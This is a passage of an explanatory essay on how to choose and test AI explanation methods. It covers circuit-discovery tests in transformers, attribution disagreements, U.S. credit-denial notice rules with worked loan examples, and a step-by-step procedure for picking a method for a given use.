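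The probe weights also had an advantage because the test increased each feature by a set amount. A weight is a slope, so it describes the effect of exactly that kind of change.

With a more complex probe, the three methods give different rankings. These correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with each other but at most 0.279 with the size of the measured effects, so agreement between methods was a poor sign of faithfulness. The results cover only one task and one layer of one small model. The attributions also explain the probe, while the interventions test GPT-2, so a method could explain the probe perfectly and still fail the test if the probe uses the features differently from GPT-2.

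### A harder test than mean ablation

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the models themselves easier to explain by training language models on Python code with nearly all the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other part of the model frozen at its average value over the training data. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability. One circuit, which selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string, has 12 parts and nine connections.

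Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test from the research organisation Redwood Research. To pass, the model must keep working when a part's value is swapped for another that the explanation treats as having the same meaning, and when a part that the explanation treats as irrelevant takes *any* value it had during training.

Mean ablation tries only one value, the average, so it is a weaker version of the second requirement. In early experiments, the full requirement was much harder to satisfy. One likely reason is that a frozen part supplies a constant, and a search can find a circuit that happens to work well with those constants. A circuit couldn't depend on random values in the same way because they would keep changing.

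They argue that unnatural average values should usually harm the model, so mean ablation is more likely to underrate a circuit than to overrate it. This is plausible for a circuit chosen in advance, but less reassuring for one that a search has selected for doing well under mean ablation. They also checked that ablating the circuit ruins the model's performance, which rules out the worst case, in which the circuit plays no part in the full model.

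They found activation patching too lenient in another way. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Each pair of test prompts used the same variable name, so patching between them left the name unchanged and missed the part of the circuit that copies it. Patching made good scores easier to get, but the circuits were less satisfying.

Their most persuasive evidence is a prediction they tested without any ablation. One circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a longer list should dilute the signal and cause errors. The complete model did make these errors on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

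### When several circuits pass the same test

A harder test would reject more circuits, but it might still leave several standing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They scored a circuit by the share of inputs on which it disagreed with the full network:

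$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs on which circuit and network agree}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Many different circuits had an error of zero, and even a single circuit had several valid accounts of what its neurons computed. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs outputs 0, 1 or 2. If we count 1 and 2 as "true", it computes "or", but if we count only 2, it computes "and".

Méloux and colleagues then started with an algorithm and looked for it inside the network, using swaps like the one in the addition example. They tried two algorithms for "exclusive or", and each matched the network perfectly in several places. So conflicting accounts of the computation passed standard tests even when they described a single model, not just when they described two models that behave alike.

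Exclusive or has four possible inputs, so a circuit needs to match the model on only four inputs to get an error of zero. A realistic task would rule out more circuits, but a realistic network also contains vastly more candidates. Circuit error also tests only whether a circuit is enough to reproduce the model's output. Adding a test like kill would reject circuits that the model can do without, but it wouldn't show whether a neuron computes "and" or "or".

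Comparing circuits with random ones doesn't narrow the choice much either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and all 75 beat every random set.

One option Méloux and colleagues discuss is to accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the model, without insisting on a single right one. An engineer who wants to stop a model from closing strings wrongly could use any circuit that lets her do that. But if she wants to know which algorithm the network runs, she may not be able to learn that from a perfect score on these tests.

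## How should someone choose a method for a given use?

A circuit, an attribution or a rationale can be good enough for one use and misleading for another, so several researchers suggest starting from the intended use when choosing a method.

### Starting from the claim

Shanklin and colleagues say the user should decide what the explanation must claim about the model before comparing any scores. They describe three kinds of considerations that can settle this. Explanatory considerations concern what the explanation is about. A bank's refusal notice, for example, explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving her, so it makes sense to compare her with an applicant it approved. Institutional considerations are the rules on what the notice must disclose. Normative considerations are the purposes of disclosure, such as helping applicants correct errors.

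Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, want developers to work in the same direction. They complain that most methods start as an algorithm, which then defines the problem it supposedly solves. The inventors of LIME, for instance, never defined which features would be the correct ones for it to highlight. Haufe and colleagues propose six steps instead:

1. Find out what users and other affected people need to know.
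2. Turn those needs into formal problems.
3. Design methods that solve these problems.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test them on data with known answers.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

Different people need different things from an explanation. A regulator may want to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model. A doctor may want to know whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance. A developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, so that she can drop the rest. Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can serve all three.

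Their main evidence concerns *suppressors*, features that have no link to the outcome but help a model remove irrelevant variation from other features. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure rises with age. A good model will subtract the part of blood pressure due to age. If it computes pressure minus half the patient's age, a 70-year-old with a pressure of 135 and a 30-year-old with a pressure of 115 both score 100.

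An attribution that gives age a large share is faithful to this model. Changing the age entry from 70 to 30 would raise the first patient's score by 20, and removing age would make the model less accurate, so age would rank as important on a removal metric. But a doctor who concluded that young people are at greater risk would be wrong. Haufe and colleagues report that gradients, integrated gradients and LIME give importance to suppressors, as do Shapley values, at least with some ways of filling in absent features.

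They also argue that, to serve the usual purposes, a method must give importance only to features statistically associated with the outcome. This seems too strong. The developer who wants to drop unused features needs to know that the model uses age. A loan applicant who suspects a mistake in her file wants to know whether correcting it would help, even if that entry does not predict default.

The blood-pressure model also illustrates the difference between a change to an entry and a change in the world. Editing the age entry changes the score, but when a patient actually grows older, her blood pressure rises too and her score stays the same. For the loan applicant, correcting a misreported entry changes only that entry, while paying off a debt is a change in the world that may alter several entries at once. One-at-a-time removal describes the correction exactly, but it describes the repayment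 only if the other entries stay the same. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues showing that reliable advice about changes in the world generally requires complete knowledge of the causes behind the data, which people rarely have.

The main objection to starting from the claim is that the user may state the wrong one. Haufe and colleagues accept that nobody can formally check whether a formal problem matches what people need, and recommend that specialists from several fields agree on it. A carefully stated requirement can also leave important choices open, as American credit law does.

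### What the credit rules settle

Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires American lenders to give the "principal reasons" when they refuse credit. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not omit a principal reason, and it must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

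Recent changes have left this duty in place. According to Shanklin and colleagues, a 2022 CFPB circular clarified that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, but the circular had only interpreted the regulation. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule in force since July 21, 2026, amended the provisions on disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs, but Shanklin and colleagues note that it did not change the notice requirements.

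The interpretation gives two example methods for selecting reasons. Both pick the factors where the applicant's score falls furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either example.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval line. Such a reference fits the purpose of explaining a refusal, matches one of the CFPB's examples, and shows the applicant where she fell short of qualifying. An average over all applicants includes people the bank refused, so it is a poorer guide to what approval takes. The CFPB also accepts that average, so the regulation supports a reference near the line but doesn't require one. Nair and colleagues' procedure would allow a reference near the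 line, but their example uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

The choice of reference applicant can change both of the loan applicant's letters. Until now, the reference applicant had a clean record. Suppose the bank declines anyone whose log-odds are more than 4 above the reference applicant's, and that two equally common kinds of applicants only just get approved. One kind has a short history and high utilisation, which puts them 4 above the reference. The other has only a delinquency, which puts them 3 above. The last two columns compare our applicant with each kind and average the results.

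| Factor | Removal, clean record | Shapley, clean record | Removal, narrowly approved | Shapley, narrowly approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| High utilisation | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The two-reason letters had no reasons in common when the reference was the clean record. When the reference is the narrowly approved applicants, both letters list inquiries first, because none of those applicants has any. The second reason still differs. Shapley gives delinquency, while removal gives history or utilisation, which are tied.

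The new reference also makes the removal letter more useful. The old letter listed history and utilisation, but an applicant who fixed both would still be 5.5 above the clean record, so the bank would refuse her again. Fixing inquiries and history would bring her down to 3, and fixing inquiries and delinquency would bring her down to 4, so she could get the loan by following either letter. The results would differ with other numbers, but in this example the choice of reference matters as much as the choice of method.

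### What the credit rules leave open

The regulation does not determine whether Shapley shares or single-factor effects should rank the reasons. Both of the CFPB's examples use systems that score each factor separately. There, a factor has the same effect whatever the other factors are, so the two methods give identical numbers when they use the same reference. In the loan model, short history and high utilisation have no separate scores because they matter only together, so it is hard to say which ranking would be "substantially similar" to the CFPB's examples.

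Shapley values avoid counting the joint effect twice, but this matters less in a notice, because the applicant never sees numbers that should add up to a total. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her, and can simply write "length of residence".

The case for single-factor effects is that notices are supposed to help people correct errors and improve their applications. The Shapley letter would not help the applicant find a mistake in her utilisation entry. But single-factor effects can miss an either/or penalty, and as the old removal letter showed, the two factors with the largest individual effects can be a poor pair to fix. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who ranks reasons by Shapley shares has to justify doing so, but they don't offer an alternative rule.

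With only four factors, the lender could avoid ranking them by naming them all. The regulation sets no number of reasons, and the CFPB only warns that more than four are unlikely to be helpful. A lender whose model has 40 factors would still need to rank them.

Another kind of disclosure could serve part of the same purpose. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in the state will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. An applicant could then spot the wrong utilisation figure whichever letter she received.

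A lender can have a well-justified ranking of factors and still send an inaccurate notice if it describes a factor badly. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage because it couldn't determine whether the applicant's income would continue. The article advises against giving "insufficient income" as the reason, since his current income was sufficient. That refusal came from the bank's underwriting, but a lender could make the same mistake when it groups a model's inputs under headings, as Nair and colleagues' procedure does. A removal metric wouldn't detect this mistake, because it tests the inputs and not the words on the notice.

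### When the chooser benefits from the result

So far the lender has been trying to find the right letter, but it may have reasons to prefer one of them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) addresses this problem. Shanklin and colleagues cite it for the point that ambiguity can let providers select explanations that are hard to contest. Haufe and colleagues similarly warn that a provider could exploit disagreement between methods to give a user arbitrary explanations.

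For example, a bank with unreliable utilisation data might prefer the Shapley letter because it attracts fewer complaints. An auditor who recalculated the letter's Shapley values would find no mistake.

The choice of reference gives the bank even more freedom. Suppose the model penalises applicants from a certain postcode. If the bank compares a refused applicant with an approved one from the same postcode, both methods assign the postcode a score of zero, because replacing a value with itself changes nothing. This is worrying because Congress intended the notices partly to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate.

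Faithfulness metrics offer little protection if the bank chooses them too. Haufe and colleagues note that developers of explanation methods could likewise pick the metric that makes their own method look most faithful.

Requiring the bank to commit to a method and a reference before seeing an application would help, but the bank could still try many combinations on old applications and commit to the one it liked best. A stronger safeguard is for someone without a stake in the result to set the reference, get access to the model, and check how often the reasons change under other defensible choices. Averaging over all the narrowly approved applicants also leaves less room for manipulation than picking one of them, although someone still has to decide which applicants count as narrowly approved.

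### Testing methods on the task

A more direct approach is to test whether explanations help with their intended job. Some of these tests don't involve people. Someone who needs to predict a model's behaviour can learn more from Bilodeau and colleagues' prediction tests than from a deletion score, and someone looking for hidden faults can learn more from the watermarks that Zhou, Booth and colleagues planted. The main weakness of planted faults is that a real model may have kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

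Tests with people come closer to real use, but their results are harder to interpret. Haufe and colleagues report a growing number of studies in which explanations had no correlation with how well people and AI performed together. They also quote a finding by Bansal and colleagues that people will accept an AI's recommendation "regardless of its correctness". If users behave like this, even a perfect explanation might not improve their decisions. Completely unfaithful explanations can also help users, as Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights would. A test with people can therefore show that a method is useful, but a separate test is needed to check whether its explanations are faithful to the model.

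A fair test should also include using no explanation method, since rerunning the model may be enough, as it is when a utilisation figure is corrected. Attributions are more useful when nobody knows which feature to suspect, as with a hidden watermark.

### More metrics, more methods or a simpler model

Reporting several metrics makes it harder to hide an unflattering result. But Stassin and colleagues found that some metrics are nearly redundant, so four good scores may provide little more evidence than one. Averaging the scores can make them harder to interpret. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for example, test different claims, and their average tests neither. It is better to report the metrics separately and to say in advance which one matters for the decision.

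Combining methods has a similar problem. Averaging the two original loan attributions gives 3 for history, 3 for utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, so three factors tie for the lender's two reasons. The average also predicts that correcting the utilisation figure would lower the score by 3, when the true fall is 4, as removal correctly gives. The averaged attributions add up to 11.5, while the Shapley values add up to the correct total of 9.5.

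Averaging makes more sense when the results are noisy estimates of the same thing, such as several runs of a sampling method. Combinations did well in the competition to find circuits, where all the methods had the same target. Running several methods can also help because a disagreement between them is a reason to look more closely. Agreement is less informative, because methods can agree with each other and still match the model poorly, as they did in Xie and Al-Moubayed's tests on GPT-2.

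A more drastic option, which Rudin argued for in 2019, is to use a model that people can interpret directly instead of explaining an opaque one. This is attractive for lenders because, if the model adds up a separate score for each factor, the two loan letters agree for any given reference and the CFPB's example methods apply as written.

The lack of interactions prevents conflicting explanations here, though, since the original loan model was also easy to read and still produced two conflicting letters. Haufe and colleagues object that people can misinterpret even simple models if they don't know how the features are related in the training data. The blood-pressure model is about as simple as a model can be, but a doctor could easily misread the role of age. Haufe and colleagues do accept that a model with fewer features leaves less to investigate.

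Madsen and colleagues propose a less drastic option, building the model so that faithfulness can be measured. Hase and colleagues train on texts with missing words for a similar purpose. Neither this approach nor Rudin's helps an auditor who has to assess a finished model.

People should report the choices behind whichever method they use. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, in a survey organised around five choices. The table applies those five choices to the lender's original Shapley letter.

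| Choice | What it settles | The lender's Shapley letter |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | The factor takes the reference applicant's value |
| Reference | What the input is compared with | An approved applicant with a clean record |
| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Not needed (integrated gradients uses one) |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count, and how much | Every combination of factors, with weights from Shapley's formula |
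| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through a network's layers | Not needed (DeepLIFT uses one) |

Such a table would let an outsider reproduce the letter and see where another lender's method differs. But disclosing a choice doesn't justify it. A complete table could state that the bank's reference applicant came from the same postcode without explaining why the bank chose that applicant. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish their reasons along with their choices.

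### A procedure for choosing

Most of these proposals can be combined into one procedure. It is untested as a whole, but there is evidence for each step. For example, a hospital might suspect that its X-ray model relies on something other than the patient's body, and want a method that will identify it.

1. *State the claim.* The hospital wants to know which regions the model's output depends on. It is not asking which regions would be enough to produce the output, or which ones are related to the disease. These are different claims, as the conflicts between comprehensiveness and sufficiency and the blood-pressure example show.

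2. *Fix the comparisons.* The hospital should decide what will replace a region, how large the regions are and how many to change at once. It should do this before seeing any scores, because these settings can decide the winner, as they did in Han and colleagues' experiment. For this claim, a sensible comparison is the same X-ray with the region filled in to look like an ordinary X-ray without the suspicious mark.

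3. *Discard methods that fail tests with known answers.* The hospital can copy Zhou, Booth and colleagues, who assigned labels at random and planted a mark that a network had to use. It should drop any method that puts no more attribution on the mark than a random map would, and it should include faint marks. Passing proves less than failing, since the bad results in Lee and colleagues' tests carried over to trained networks better than the good ones. The test must also match the claim, or it may eliminate a method for correctly measuring something else.

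4. *Compare the remaining methods with random and best-attainable scores.* The metric should match the claim, which here points to comprehensiveness or deletion. A raw score means little without these limits, as Edin and colleagues showed. A full search for the best score is impractical on large images, so the hospital may have to settle for the best ranking that any method, or a network trained for the purpose, has found.

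5. *Vary the baseline.* A win with a single baseline isn't enough, given how much Picard and colleagues' deletion rankings changed. The hospital should try every replacement that it could defend for its claim, such as several ways of filling in a region realistically. It can give less weight to a reversal that occurs only with scrambled pixels, which look nothing like an X-ray.

6. *Test on the task.* The hospital can give its engineers some models with a planted fault and some without, and count how often they identify the faulty ones. Some engineers should use the leading methods, some should have no explanations, and some should simply cover parts of the image and run the model again.

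If the ranking is still unstable at step 5, the hospital should first find out why. It can keep the baseline fixed and repeat the comparison on a new sample of X-rays. If the order changes, the cause may be noise, and using more images may stabilize the ranking. If two methods remain too close to separate, the hospital can treat them as tied and use the one that takes less compute.

If the best method is clear under each baseline but differs between baselines, testing more images won't help. The claim is probably too vague, and the hospital should decide which baseline best represents the change it cares about. If it has no reason to prefer one, it should rely only on findings that hold for all of them. For example, the loan applicant's inquiries came first in both letters once the lender compared her with narrowly approved applicants.

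When no finding holds for every defensible choice, the hospital can stop looking for a general explanation and run the model on the particular changes that worry it. A lender doesn't have that option, because it must send the applicant accurate reasons. If those reasons change from one defensible reference to another, the lender has a good argument for using a simpler model.
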